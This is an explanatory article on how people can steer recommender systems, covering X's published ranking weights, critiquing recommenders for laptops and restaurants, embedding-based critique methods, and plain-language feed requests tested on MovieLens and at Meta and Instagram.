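# How people can supervise recommender systems with critiques, rankings and dashboards

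## How recommenders learn, and where a person can step in

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. It fills the home page of a streaming service, the "you may also like" row in an online shop and the feed of a social network. Most recommenders learn from users' behaviour. When a user clicks on an item, likes it, scrolls past it or stays on it for forty seconds, the system treats these actions, called engagement signals, as evidence about what to show next.

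People can also give a recommender direct feedback, which is anything they deliberately tell it about items or their own tastes. They might press "Not interested", answer a pop-up that asks whether a post was worth their time, type "like this, but less violent", or delete an entry from a list of their supposed interests. How much effect this feedback can have depends on where it enters the system.

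### From a huge stock to a short list

Large recommenders have too many items to examine each one closely on every visit, so they work in stages. The first, candidate generation, cuts a stock of perhaps billions of items down to a manageable pool. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this stage as favouring recall over precision, meaning that it should let in most of what might suit the user, even if many unsuitable items get in too, because later stages can remove them. A common technique gives every user and every item an embedding, a list of numbers that places them in a shared space, and fetches the items nearest to the user. An item left out at this stage cannot appear, however well it would have scored in later ones.

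X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. According to X (2026), the feed draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by strangers found by a similarity search. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 version of the code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. Published code is imperfect evidence, though. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 points where the 2025 release depended on models, settings or lists that X had left out, and it notes that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it disclosed.

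After retrieval, a model predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, open its author's profile and so on. The fifteen actions in X's May 2026 description include four ways of rejecting a post: marking it "not interested", muting its author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

The ranking formula then turns the predictions into a single number. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give its general form:

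score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, fₖ(u, i) is the k-th prediction (say, the probability that u replies to i), and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that prediction. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total. A few terms don't depend on the user, such as an estimate of how likely the item is to break the platform's rules.

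Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the predictions and the weights do different jobs. A prediction is a forecast that later events can prove wrong, while a weight is the platform's judgement of what a reaction is worth. More data can improve the forecast of a reply, but the platform has to decide how much the probability of a reply should count relative to the probability of a like. X weighted it 27 times as heavily in its 2023 code (13.5 against 0.5) and ten times as heavily in August 2026 (5.0 against 0.5).

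The weights on rejection are much larger. Social Media Today lists them as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. These figures led to a rumour that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, and the formula doesn't count what other people have already done. People seldom report anything, so the predicted probability of a report is usually tiny and needs a large weight to move the total.

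Platforms typically choose weights through A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups of users. One common measure is retention, or whether people keep coming back, which can be tracked by daily active users, for example. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found no agreed method for finding the weights that serve retention best. Experiments require many large, long tests. Estimates from past logs are more precise, but they mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users.

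After showing the list, the system records what the user does with each item and adds these records to the training data. Retraining then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) so that its predictions fit the records better. On X, the feed can change before retraining, because the ranking model takes the user's recent actions as input when it scores new candidates.

### In what sense this is an agent

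A system that runs this loop is an agent in a modest, technical sense, because it repeatedly chooses items to show a person and adjusts its choices to the response. It need not have wishes of its own. People at the company set its target at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to the whole company's goals, a team's goals over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide after a week or two whether to launch a feature, or the predictions inside the ranking formula. One user's feedback affects the ranking, but whether it affects the higher levels depends on what the company chooses to measure.

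A large language model can read and write ordinary prose, so it lets such an agent use more kinds of information. A traditional recommender represents a film as an identification number and a record of who watched it. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 200 studies, describes systems that use a language model as a helper, for instance to turn item descriptions into features or to infer a user's tastes from written comments. In other systems, the language model produces the recommendations itself. The most ambitious designs give it a memory of the user and access to search tools, and let it revise its choices over several rounds.

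This lets people supervise a recommender with a sentence like "no politics after eight in the evening". A recommender needs more than a language model's architecture to use such a sentence. X's ranking model is a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) adapted from Grok-1, the language model of its sister company xAI, but its input is a history of likes, replies and shares rather than instructions.

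### Plenty of behaviour, few statements

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. A stated preference is one the person expresses when asked or when using a control. Both can differ from the person's reflective preference, which is what they would want from their recommendations after thinking about it. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly. Clicks and answers are both evidence about it, but they often conflict.

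Behavioural data is plentiful, since every item on the screen produces a record, even if the user only scrolls past it. But the records are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which could be because of the awards, the artist or her dress. Attention can even signify dislike. 404 Media (2026), reporting on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described X's feed as learning what users hate and then showing them more of it.

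Direct feedback shows intent more clearly. A person who presses "Not interested" wants to see less of something, although the system still has to infer whether they object to the topic, the author or the tone. But direct feedback is scarce. On most platforms at the workshop, at most a few percent of users use any control other than following an account.

Different kinds of direct feedback are scarce in different ways. A user control is a button or setting that directly changes what the system shows later. It is always available, so the people who use it select themselves. In an item-level survey, the platform asks a sample of users a question about one item they have just seen. Because the sample is random, the platform can learn something from a fairly small number of answers about users who never touch a control, provided that those users answer. Behavioural data is plentiful, but like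 feedback from controls it overrepresents some users, since a small share of them accounts for most of the engagement.

The ranking formula also requires the model to be most accurate about the actions for which it has the fewest examples. With a weight of −43, an error of 0.001 in the predicted chance of "not interested" shifts a post's score by 0.043. An error in the predicted chance of a like would have to be 86 times as large to have the same effect.

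### Four places to step in

A person can supervise a recommender by judging items, comparing items, stating wishes, or correcting the profile that the system keeps.

A person judges an item by giving a response to it, such as three stars or "not worth my time". The system records the user, item and response, as it does for a click, so engineers can train a model to predict judgements the same way they train it to predict clicks. YouTube, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, has used the survey answers it receives "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". Judgements therefore change the model and can add a new prediction to the ranking formula, though the platform must still choose its weight. They don't change the current list unless the button that records them is also a control. A critique is a judgement that also says how a better item would differ ("like this but cheaper"),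 so it includes a wish.

A person can rank item A above item B without saying how good either one is. Engineers can train a model on such comparisons so that the more A's score exceeds B's, the higher the predicted chance that someone prefers A. Comparisons could also help set the weights. If a user ranks A above B, weights that agree with her must satisfy Σₖ wₖ [fₖ(u, A) − fₖ(u, B)] > 0, and each further comparison can rule out more of the possible weights. This is possible in principle, but the usual A/B tests measure how whole groups respond, without having anyone rank items.

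A stated wish concerns items that the person has not seen yet. Carroll and colleagues add it to the ranking formula as one more term:

score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, and v(u, i, r) estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request. The weight w_control sets how much the request counts relative to everything the system has inferred from behaviour. A new request changes the list at once, with no retraining. But reordering achieves little if the system has already gathered a pool with nothing suitable in it, so Carroll and colleagues designed their method to act on retrieval as well. Muting a keyword is a much cruder control. X removes matching posts before it scores anything, so no prediction can bring them back.

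Correcting the profile requires an editable profile, a readable description of a person's tastes that the person can change and that the recommender then uses. If the system uses the description whenever it builds a list, an edit changes an input and carries over to later lists, while the model's parameters and the weights stay the same. The effect of the edit depends on what else the system uses. If the ranking also draws on an embedding learned from years of clicks, that embedding can still reflect an interest after the person has deleted it from the description.

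### A model of approval

Chatbot developers face a similar shortage of human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People couldn't read every answer or fill in a survey about every video, so in both settings developers use a model of approval as a substitute for what people want.

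Recommenders share this weakness with chatbots, because a system that picks the items with the highest predicted approval will tend to pick those whose approval it overestimates. A recommender mostly chooses among things that other people have made, though, and it predicts approval for each user, whereas chatbot developers commonly pool the judgements of many raters. Carroll and colleagues added a further step between the person and the prediction by training their predictor on 220,000 approval judgements simulated by a language model.

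### One user and one unwanted topic

Suppose that Maria enjoys posts about old aircraft. Before a flight she nervously lingers on several posts about plane crashes, and a feed like X's begins to fill with them. Her recent history now resembles that of people who read about air disasters, so the similarity search fetches more such posts, and the model predicts that she will stay on the next one for 20 seconds, with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a reply. X's weight for each second of viewing is 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The three terms come to 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12. A predicted 0.1% chance of "not interested" takes off 0.043, and the post still scores 0.077. (The weights are real. The predictions are invented, and the sum leaves out several dozen other terms and any rescaling.)

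Maria presses "Not interested" on a few crash posts. This lowers the score of a similar post only if it raises the model's estimate of the chance that she will press the button again; it does not subtract the full 43 points. If the estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the penalty becomes 0.129 (0.3% of 43), the score falls just below zero, and X's code places the post below every post with a positive score. She may not notice the change immediately, because a refresh within three minutes can reuse candidate posts that the system scored before she pressed. If she looks at each crash post for 20 seconds before pressing the button, she also gives the system a signal of interest.

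Maria can also correct the system in other ways, if the platform offers them. Muting the word "crash" works immediately, but it also removes posts about stock market crashes and lets through accident posts that say "wreckage" instead. A written request, "old aircraft yes, accidents no", states the distinction she wants, but it works only if w_control is large enough to outweigh those predicted 20 seconds. If her profile contains the line "air accidents", she can delete it. If the profile just says "aviation", deleting that would remove the old aircraft as well. A comparison could help in that case. The system could show her a restored biplane beside a crash report, and if she picks the biplane, it gains evidence that she objects to the accidents.

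## Critiques of recommended items

When Maria picks the biplane post over the crash report, the system has to infer why. A critique such as "like this but cheaper" gives part of the reason, and a recommender can use it to choose the next item. Researchers built such recommenders for restaurants, cars and flats in the 1990s.

*Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy et al., 2004) describes a session as a series of recommend-review-revise cycles. The system recommends an item, the person reviews it, and the system revises its model of what she wants. In the simplest version, the system removes every item that doesn't satisfy her critique, then shows the remaining item most similar to the one she critiqued. The session ends when she accepts an item or gives up.

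Contreras and Salamó, in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*, write a critique as a feature, a type and a value. If a person looking at a $300 camera asks for "a cheaper camera", the critique is (price, <, $300). The person doesn't have to think of a price limit, because the limit is the price of the camera on the screen. "I do not like Sony cameras" becomes (manufacturer, <>, Sony), where <> means "anything but".

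### Why reacting is easier than specifying

A search form works well for people who already know what they want, but Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, argue that many people construct their preferences while they learn what is available. A decision analyst can try to elicit someone's full preferences by asking, for instance, whether a 30-square-metre home an hour from the centre is better than a 20-square-metre one five minutes away, but even professionals answer such questions inconsistently.

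Forms can also lead people to state the wrong preference. Suppose a student wants an unfurnished place, and the form asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She may tick "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. In an example from Viappiani et al., this steers her away from an unfurnished studio at the same rent and nine minutes closer to the university. If she had seen a furnished room first, she could have objected to the furniture.

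Examples can narrow what people ask for, because people judge by what they see. If all the cheap laptops on the screen weigh about 3 kg, a buyer may never think of asking for a lighter one. Viappiani and his co-authors therefore add "suggestions" to the best matches. These are items that are not the best choice under the preferences stated so far, but would probably become the best if the person stated one more. Their simplest method picks the items with the fewest others that equal or surpass them on the stated preferences.

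In a test with 40 people, suggestions raised decision accuracy by up to 78% for about the same effort. Decision accuracy is the share of users who stick with their choice after looking through every option. The baseline was the same critiquing tool without suggestions, so the figure measures the effect of the choice of examples rather than of critiquing itself.

### Five laptops

Suppose that Maria is shopping for a laptop and the shop has five. It shows her laptop A. She says "cheaper", sees laptop B, and says "lighter". (The laptops are invented.)

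| Laptop | Price | Weight | Screen | After "cheaper" | After "lighter", without memory | After "lighter", with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | 1.8 kg | 15 in | out | **next** | out |
| B | €900 | 2.0 kg | 15 in | **next** | out | out |
| C | €800 | 1.5 kg | 13 in | candidate | candidate | **next** |
| D | €1,300 | 1.1 kg | 14 in | out | candidate | out |
| E | €700 | 2.4 kg | 16 in | candidate | out | out |

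Each of these is a unit critique, which concerns one feature. "Cheaper" leaves B, C and E, and the system shows B because it is the most like A. "Lighter" then leaves A, C and D. A system without memory shows A, which Maria has just turned down, because it is the most like B. If she says "cheaper" again, she gets B again, and she can repeat this cycle indefinitely without seeing C, which satisfies both critiques.

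Incremental critiquing keeps earlier critiques in force. Maria's request to pay less than €1,000 still applies, so only C remains. Chen and Pu's *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (2007) cites an evaluation with live users in which incremental critiquing reduced the number of cycles by up to 34%.

Maria could also have reached C in one step with a compound critique, by asking for something cheaper and lighter. Early systems had a few fixed compound critiques, such as "sportier" for cars, which meant a bigger engine, faster acceleration and a higher price. "Sportier" is useless once no sporty cars are left among the candidates, so Reilly and his co-authors had the system work out new critiques in every cycle. It compares each remaining item with the one on the screen and notes the differences. Relative to A, for example, B is cheaper and heavier, while C is cheaper, lighter and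 smaller. The Apriori algorithm, which retailers use to find products that customers often buy together, then looks for recurring combinations of differences.

Among the four other laptops, "cheaper but heavier" fits two and "cheaper and lighter" fits one. A critique's support is the share of items it fits. A critique with low support removes more items when the user picks it, but it is also less likely to fit what she is looking for. With a catalogue of 120 computers, the method found over 200 compound critiques at the start of a session, and the system offered five of them. Reilly and colleagues report that this cut the average number of cycles by up to 40%, but they tested it with simulated users, each of which had a target computer and picked only critiques that the target satisfied.

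Chen and Pu cite a larger drop, from 29 cycles to 6, for sessions where users selected compound critiques. That comparison may overstate the method's benefit, since people are more likely to pick a ready-made critique when it matches what they want.

### When critiques contradict each other

Maria looks at C and says "lighter" again. Only D weighs less, but it costs €1,300, and she had asked for something under €1,000. If the system treats both critiques as strict filters, it has no items left to recommend.

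Critiques often leave users with few or no matching items. In *User Experience and The Role of Personalization in Critiquing-Based Conversational Recommendation* (2023), Rana, Sanner and colleagues asked 228 people, mostly students, to find a Toronto restaurant for an occasion such as lunch with a business client. In each of five rounds, they saw up to three restaurants and could change the limits on price, distance, cuisine and type of place. With one version of the system, which picked at random among the restaurants that fitted the critiques, 56% of users had fewer than three matches at some point, and 46% had none. To get more matches, users most often accepted a higher price, more cuisines or a longer drive.

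To resolve the conflict, a system can ask Maria to withdraw a critique, as the restaurant system did. It can also enforce the newest critique and satisfy as many of the older ones as possible, which gives her D. But this treats her as willing to pay €500 more than C costs to save 400 grams, which she has not said.

Example-critiquing with a weighted model makes the trade-off explicit. In the version that Chen and Pu describe, each feature has a weight for its importance to the user, and the system ranks items by a weighted sum:

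U(o) = Σₐ wₐ · vₐ(o)

Here vₐ(o) measures how good item o is on feature a, and wₐ is the weight of that feature. When the user critiques an item, she marks each feature as one to keep, one to improve, or one to compromise on, for which she will accept whatever the system suggests. The system raises the weights of the features she wants to improve and lowers the weights of those she will compromise on. For electronic products, it retrieves the items that best meet the requested improvements, then ranks them by the weighted sum.

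In Maria's case, each feature can be scored from 0 for the worst of the five laptops to 1 for the best, with a larger screen counting as better. With weights of 0.5 for price, 0.4 for lightness and 0.1 for the screen, C scores 0.69 and D scores 0.43. If Maria asks for a lighter laptop and accepts a higher price, the weights might move to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. D then scores 0.73 and C scores 0.65. With the screen's weight fixed at 0.1, D overtakes C once the weight on lightness passes about 0.63, so whether one click brings up D depends on how far the designers let a click move the weights.

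Viappiani and colleagues handle the problem with soft constraints, which measure how badly an item violates a preference. If someone wants a flat of at least 30 square metres but would accept slightly less, the penalty is 0 from 30 upwards, 1 below 25, and 0.2 × (30 − x) for a size x in between. A flat of 28 square metres gets a penalty of 0.4 and can still be recommended. The system adds up each item's penalties and shows the items with the lowest totals.

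The numbers in such a model are guesses that suit most users but fit some badly, which is a reason to show several items at once. If the model's error stays within a known bound, the chance that the user's true favourite is among the top few depends on that bound and on how many preferences she has stated, but not on the size of the catalogue. The chance falls quickly as she states more preferences. Viappiani and his co-authors therefore propose using the model to narrow thousands of options to about 20, then switching to simple tweaks that don't use a model.

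### What happened when people tried these systems

Compound critiques proposed by the system save typing and thought, but the person can only choose from the critiques offered. *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents* (Chen and Pu, 2006) compared such a system with example-critiquing, where users compose their own critiques. When people composed their own, they made more accurate decisions, found the process less mentally taxing, and were more confident in their choice and more willing to buy. Chen and Pu (2007) add that 36.1% of the participants still preferred the ready-made critiques. Most of these participants had decided faster with them because the system had correctly predicted what they were about to ask for.

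One remedy is to offer both ready-made and self-made critiques. In the 2007 study, adding a panel for self-made critiques to the system with ready-made ones improved accuracy and lowered mental effort. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems*, which reports three user trials, also found that the hybrid design scored highest on users' confidence and intention to return. Letting people choose which of several items to critique, rather than showing them only one, made their decisions more accurate, especially in the first cycle, and saved them effort in later cycles.

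These studies measure success differently. A low number of cycles could mean that the user found the right laptop quickly or that she settled early for the wrong one. Measuring decision accuracy distinguishes these cases, but it requires every participant to look through the whole catalogue afterwards, which is feasible with a few dozen cameras but not with a video platform.

With a large catalogue, the system also needs some information about the user before her first critique. Rana and colleagues tested a second version of the restaurant system, which ranked the matching restaurants by their similarity to ten that the user had picked beforehand. Users of this version first saw their eventual choice after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 3.5 for the random version. At some point, 35% of them had no matching restaurants, compared with 46% for the random version. The number of critiques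 hardly differed. The tests were one-sided, so the evidence that fewer users ran out of matches (p = 0.039) is weaker than it looks.

Contreras and Salamó's system looks for earlier users who made the same critiques of the same products and recommends what those users finally accepted, also taking ratings into account. It therefore needs a record of past critiquing sessions, which a new shop doesn't have.

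### Critiques without a table of features

A film's melancholy is not a listed attribute like a laptop's price or weight. Many modern recommenders represent films and users by embeddings, whose numbers are unlabeled. Such a system must identify which change in the numbers corresponds to "less melancholy" before it can act on that critique.

Luo, Sanner and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to critique recommended items with phrases from users' reviews. Li, Sanner and colleagues (2020), in *A Ranking Optimization Approach to Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems*, set out the steps of this method and revised one of them.

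The recommender gives user u a vector z and item i a vector dᵢ, and it scores the item by their inner product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The system counts how often each user's reviews contain each phrase. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the user's vector from her counts:

z ≈ Σₖ mₖ eₖ + b

Here mₖ is her count for phrase k and b is a constant. The regression learns eₖ, the direction in which a user's vector tends to lie when she writes about k. If people who often write "pork" in restaurant reviews have similar vectors, e_pork points towards those vectors.

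When a user rejects phrase k in turn t, the system builds a critique vector zᵗ = −c·eₖ + b, where c is her own count for the phrase, or her average count if that is larger. It adds this to her original vector:

z_new = z + θ₁z¹ + … + θₜzᵗ

The weights θ set how much each critique counts. Luo and his co-authors choose them by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits. This finds the weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the difference in scores between items whose reviews lack the phrase and items whose reviews contain it.

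Li and his co-authors object that this almost always produces extreme weights. The gap is a linear function of each θ, so it is generally widest at one end of the permitted range, where the critique is either applied at full strength or fully reversed. In their own version, every item with the phrase should lose at least one point and every item without it should gain at least one. The program penalises shortfalls but doesn't reward changes larger than one point, and otherwise it keeps the weights close to a plain average.

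They tested both versions on restaurant reviews from Yelp, with simulated users who had a target restaurant and up to ten critiques to reach it. Each simulated user rejected whichever phrase differed most between the recommended restaurants and the target. The target entered the top 20 in 13.4% of sessions with the new version and 7.6% with the old one. Plain averaging, which uses no optimisation, reached 8.6%, so the old optimisation made results worse with these simulated users.

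In one successful session, the simulated user's target was a gelato shop. The system first recommended a Mexican restaurant, and the user rejected "taco". The user then rejected "pork" at the next place and "cake" at a Japanese cheesecake shop, after which the system recommended the gelato shop. A person looking for gelato would probably have said "dessert" at the start, but this method only accepts phrases for what the user doesn't want.

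### Moving a belief instead of a point

*Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* reports that solving the linear program at every turn took about ten times as long as the alternatives it tested. Yang, Shen and Sanner (2021), in *Bayesian Critiquing with Keyphrase Activation Vectors for VAE-based Recommender Systems*, replace the program with a formula. Their recommender compresses a user's ratings into a statistical belief about her tastes, which consists of a best estimate, the vector μ, and a covariance matrix Σ that measures how uncertain the estimate is in each direction.

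They find the direction of a phrase from the items. For "musical", they take the vectors of some films that carry this tag and some that don't, and train a classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction v at right angles to the boundary points towards the musicals. A critique of "musical" then updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + τ v vᵀ)⁻¹

μ_new = Σ_new (Σ⁻¹μ + τ y v)

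The number y is the taste for musicals that the critique is taken to express. For "less of this" it is the lowest value that any phrase had for this user at the start, and for "more of this" it is the highest. The number τ says how far the system trusts the critique. The second line is easier to read in an equivalent form:

μ_new = μ + Σv · (y − vᵀμ) / (1/τ + vᵀΣv)

The term vᵀμ is the user's current estimated taste for musicals. The update moves μ in the direction Σv, where v is the phrase's direction, in proportion to the difference between what she said and what the system predicted. μ moves further where the estimate was uncertain or where τ is high.

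Suppose a user has μ = (1, 0.5), Σ is the identity matrix (equal uncertainty in every direction), and "musical" points along v = (0.6, 0.8). Her estimated taste for musicals is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. She says "fewer musicals", with y = −1 and τ = 1. Her vector moves to (0.4, −0.3), and her estimated taste for musicals drops to 0. A film at (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, scores 0.5 before and after. If she repeats the critique, the estimate falls only to −0.33, because the first critique reduced the uncertainty in that direction. With τ = 9, the first critique alone would have lowered the estimate to −0.8.

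Yang and her co-authors compared this with an earlier model that trained one network to predict both ratings and phrases and averaged each critique into the user's vector. In five rounds with simulated users, their method ranked the target item in the top five or ten far more often, and its lead grew with each round. It stayed ahead when they replaced 30% or even 50% of the critiques with random ones.

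Both methods sort items into those that have a phrase and those that don't. This is too crude for many phrases, since a film can be slightly or unbearably violent. They also assume that a phrase doesn't apply if reviewers never mention it, so a restaurant whose reviews don't mention noise counts as not noisy. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) addresses the first problem by measuring how strongly such an attribute applies to each item.

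### Features that a language model writes

Language models can supply the missing table of features. But if a model describes each item in free text, it may label one album "Blues music" and a similar one "Blues great hits". Most descriptions then apply to only one item, so critiquing a description would affect almost no other items.

*AgenticTagger* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes a vocabulary of descriptors before labelling the catalogue. A stronger language model proposes a small set of descriptors from a sample of items. Many copies of a faster, weaker model try to apply them and report where they don't fit, and the stronger model revises the set. The process then repeats within each group, so that "Rock" divides into narrower terms such as "Glam Rock". Finally, the models give each item one descriptor per level. For a news feed with 67,000 items, about 2,700 descriptors were enough.

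A recommender can use these descriptors as an address. It predicts the next item by generating the broadest descriptor first and then the narrower ones, so a person can steer it by ruling out some of the broad ones. In contrast to a shift along a learned direction, she can read exactly what she has ruled out. (CTRL-Rec, which scores items against whole sentences, doesn't confine her to a vocabulary at all.)

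Xie and co-authors tested this on Amazon reviews. A language model simulated the user by reading the description of the item that the real customer went on to review and selecting every broad descriptor that might apply. The recommender then had to stay within the selection. Its score on NDCG@10, a measure that rewards placing the right item near the top of a list of ten, rose by 40% for sports goods, 74% for beauty products and 19% for CDs. The right beauty product appeared in the top ten in 12.8% of cases, up from 7.4%.

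The paper acknowledges that this setting "leaks" the answer to the recommender. The baseline also gets no hint, so any correct hint about the category, including the shop's own department names, would produce some of the gain. Strict filters can also still hide relevant items. An album that is both rock and blues gets only one of the two labels at a given level, so a customer who allows only "Blues" will never see it if the models labeled it "Rock".

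Simulated users are standard in critiquing research. Rana and colleagues noted in 2023 that the papers on critiquing with embeddings had all relied on them. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they can establish that a correct critique moves the ranking in the right direction, but not that people will think of a useful critique, mean by "cheap" what the reviewers meant, or have the patience for ten rounds. Random errors, like those Yang and her co-authors added, are a poor substitute for human errors, which tend to be systematic. For example, a buyer who has only seen heavy laptops consistently fails to ask for a lighter one.

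A simulated user also has a fixed target from the start, whereas the original argument for critiquing was that people discover what they want as they go. In the restaurant study, most users of the personalised version had seen their eventual choice by the third round. They had to continue, but they could have left their settings alone, and in the fourth round many changed cuisine or distance to look for something better. Most simulations would have ended the session as a success as soon as the target appeared.

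## Requests in plain language

Users can only critique items they have been shown, but they can request posts that nobody has written yet. Suppose Maria types "respectful posts that disagree with me" into the settings of her feed. A recommender that only predicts likes, replies and viewing time can't use this request, because it doesn't measure whether a post is respectful, and her history may show that she mostly reads people who agree with her.

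To act on Maria's sentence, the system needs a component that compares it with the content of each post, because predicting how she will use the feedback buttons isn't enough. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction at Meta, where they built a system that lets people adjust their feed in their own words. They compared the platform's existing estimates of the chance that a user would press "Show less" for posts that matched the user's request and posts that didn't. The estimates should have been clearly higher for the posts that didn't match, but at the 90th percentile they were 0.199 for those posts and 0.208 for the matching ones.

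### Turning a sentence into a score

In CTRL-Rec, this component is v(u, i, r), the request term in the ranking formula. Carroll and colleagues use a language model only beforehand, to produce examples from which models that need much less computation can learn to estimate this term. MovieLens, the public collection of film ratings on which they tested their method, has about 87,000 films, so having the language model rate each film against the request would take about 87,000 calls per request.

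They began by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write requests in ten categories. Some applied to one evening ("need something short"), some were standing rules, and others compared films ("like Blade Runner but comedic") or merely named a mood ("something gentle"). Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film. Llama 3.1 70B then rated how well randomly chosen films fitted the requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Instead of taking the single number that the model would have printed, Carroll and colleagues used the probability P(n) that it gave to each possible rating n, and calculated the average:

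rating = Σₙ n · P(n)

If the model assigns a 10% probability to a rating of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the film's score is the weighted average, 4.2. This distinguishes between films that would otherwise all have received a 4. Repeating the process produced the 220,000 simulated judgements.

They then trained two embedding models to imitate these judgements. One model, f, turns the user and the request into a vector, and the other, g, turns an item into a vector. Training adjusts both until the inner product comes close to the language model's rating:

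v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r)ᵀ g(i)

An item's vector doesn't depend on the request, so the system can compute and store item vectors in advance. When Maria types her sentence, the system embeds it once and takes the dot product of the result with each stored vector. If her request's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a post at (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.94 and a post at (0.9, −0.5) scores 0.42. For ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least 10⁸ times as efficient as rating each item separately.

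The saving comes with a loss of detail, because g has to summarise an item before anyone has asked about it. A language model that processes the request and the post together can look for details missing from the stored vector. Maria's request is also harder than most requests for films, since the system needs information about her opinions to interpret "disagree with me". The formula allows for this because f takes both the user and the request as inputs, but the film experiments are a weak test of this ability.

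People can also manipulate scores based on text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which someone subtly rewrites an item's description to promote it. On a social network, an author could add courteous phrases to an insult to raise its score.

### Finding items before ranking them

If the candidate pool contains no respectful opponents, the system cannot rank one at the top, however much weight it gives v. But because v is an inner product, the system can look up the items whose vectors best match her request, much as it already looks up those that best match her history. Her request then applies to the whole stock of items instead of a few thousand candidates.

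*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part of the system behind Instagram's interest settings contributes. When a user adds an interest such as "Painting", the system searches for matching videos, raises their scores in the ranking and reserves a few top positions for them. The researchers randomly assigned users to five groups, removed these components one after another, and recorded whether a newly added interest brought at least one matching video on the same day. Removing the score increase lowered the share of new interests that did so by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved positions lowered it by another 11.1, and removing the search lowered it by a further 13.7.

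The search therefore made the largest difference, though it accounted for less than half of the 33.5-point total. Its share also depends on the order of removal. The search was removed last, after the system had lost its means of moving the search's results up the list, so its effect might have been larger if it had been removed first. *Climber-Pilot* (2026) reports that, in another live test, the like rate was 4.10% higher when the retrieval model received a target genre as an instruction, but a genre label is much simpler than a sentence like Maria's.

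### The weight between request and habit

Once the candidates include some suitable posts, the order depends on w, the weight on the request. In an invented example, post A is an angry rant by someone Maria agrees with, B is a polite objection by a journalist she sometimes reads, and C is a careful essay by a stranger from the other side. Their base scores, which come from her behaviour, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their request scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

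| w | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.10 | B, C, A |
| 4 | 1.30 | 3.80 | 3.90 | C, B, A |

B overtakes A when w passes 0.43, C overtakes A at 0.75, and C overtakes B at 3. Between 0.75 and 3, changing the weight doesn't change the order. Beyond 3, C ranks above B, even though B does well on both counts and C fits the request only slightly better and has half the base score.

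In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films by each score separately and combined the two ranks, because this worked better than adding the scores. They suspect this is because the two scores were spread very differently between 0 and 1, a difference that ranking removes. For example, if most base scores lay between 0.01 and 0.05 while request scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, adding them would let the request decide almost everything even at w = 1.

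They also discard how far apart the items are. Maria's posts rank A, B, C by base score and C, B, A by request score. B is second in both, so A leads if behaviour has the larger weight and C leads if the request does. B, the compromise that won at w = 0.5 and w = 2, can at best tie for first.

### Tests on films

Steerability is how far recommendations change in the intended direction when a person gives an instruction. Carroll and colleagues measured it with a reachability experiment, which tests how closely one user's recommendations can be made to resemble another's. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to turn the first user's top ten into the second's. The baseline allowed only filters for genre and decade, like those on the film site Letterboxd. The other condition added requests written by a language model. The model received the current and target lists, wrote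 a request, received the resulting list and tried again, up to three times from each starting set of filters.

Filters alone closed most of the gap between users with very different lists. Requests then closed about 45% of the remaining gap for these pairs and about 30% for pairs that started out similar. The gap is the distance between the average embeddings of the two lists, so a list can come close to the target without sharing any films with it. The simulated user had an exact target list, and the experimenters kept its best attempt, so the results estimate what requests can achieve for a skilled user.

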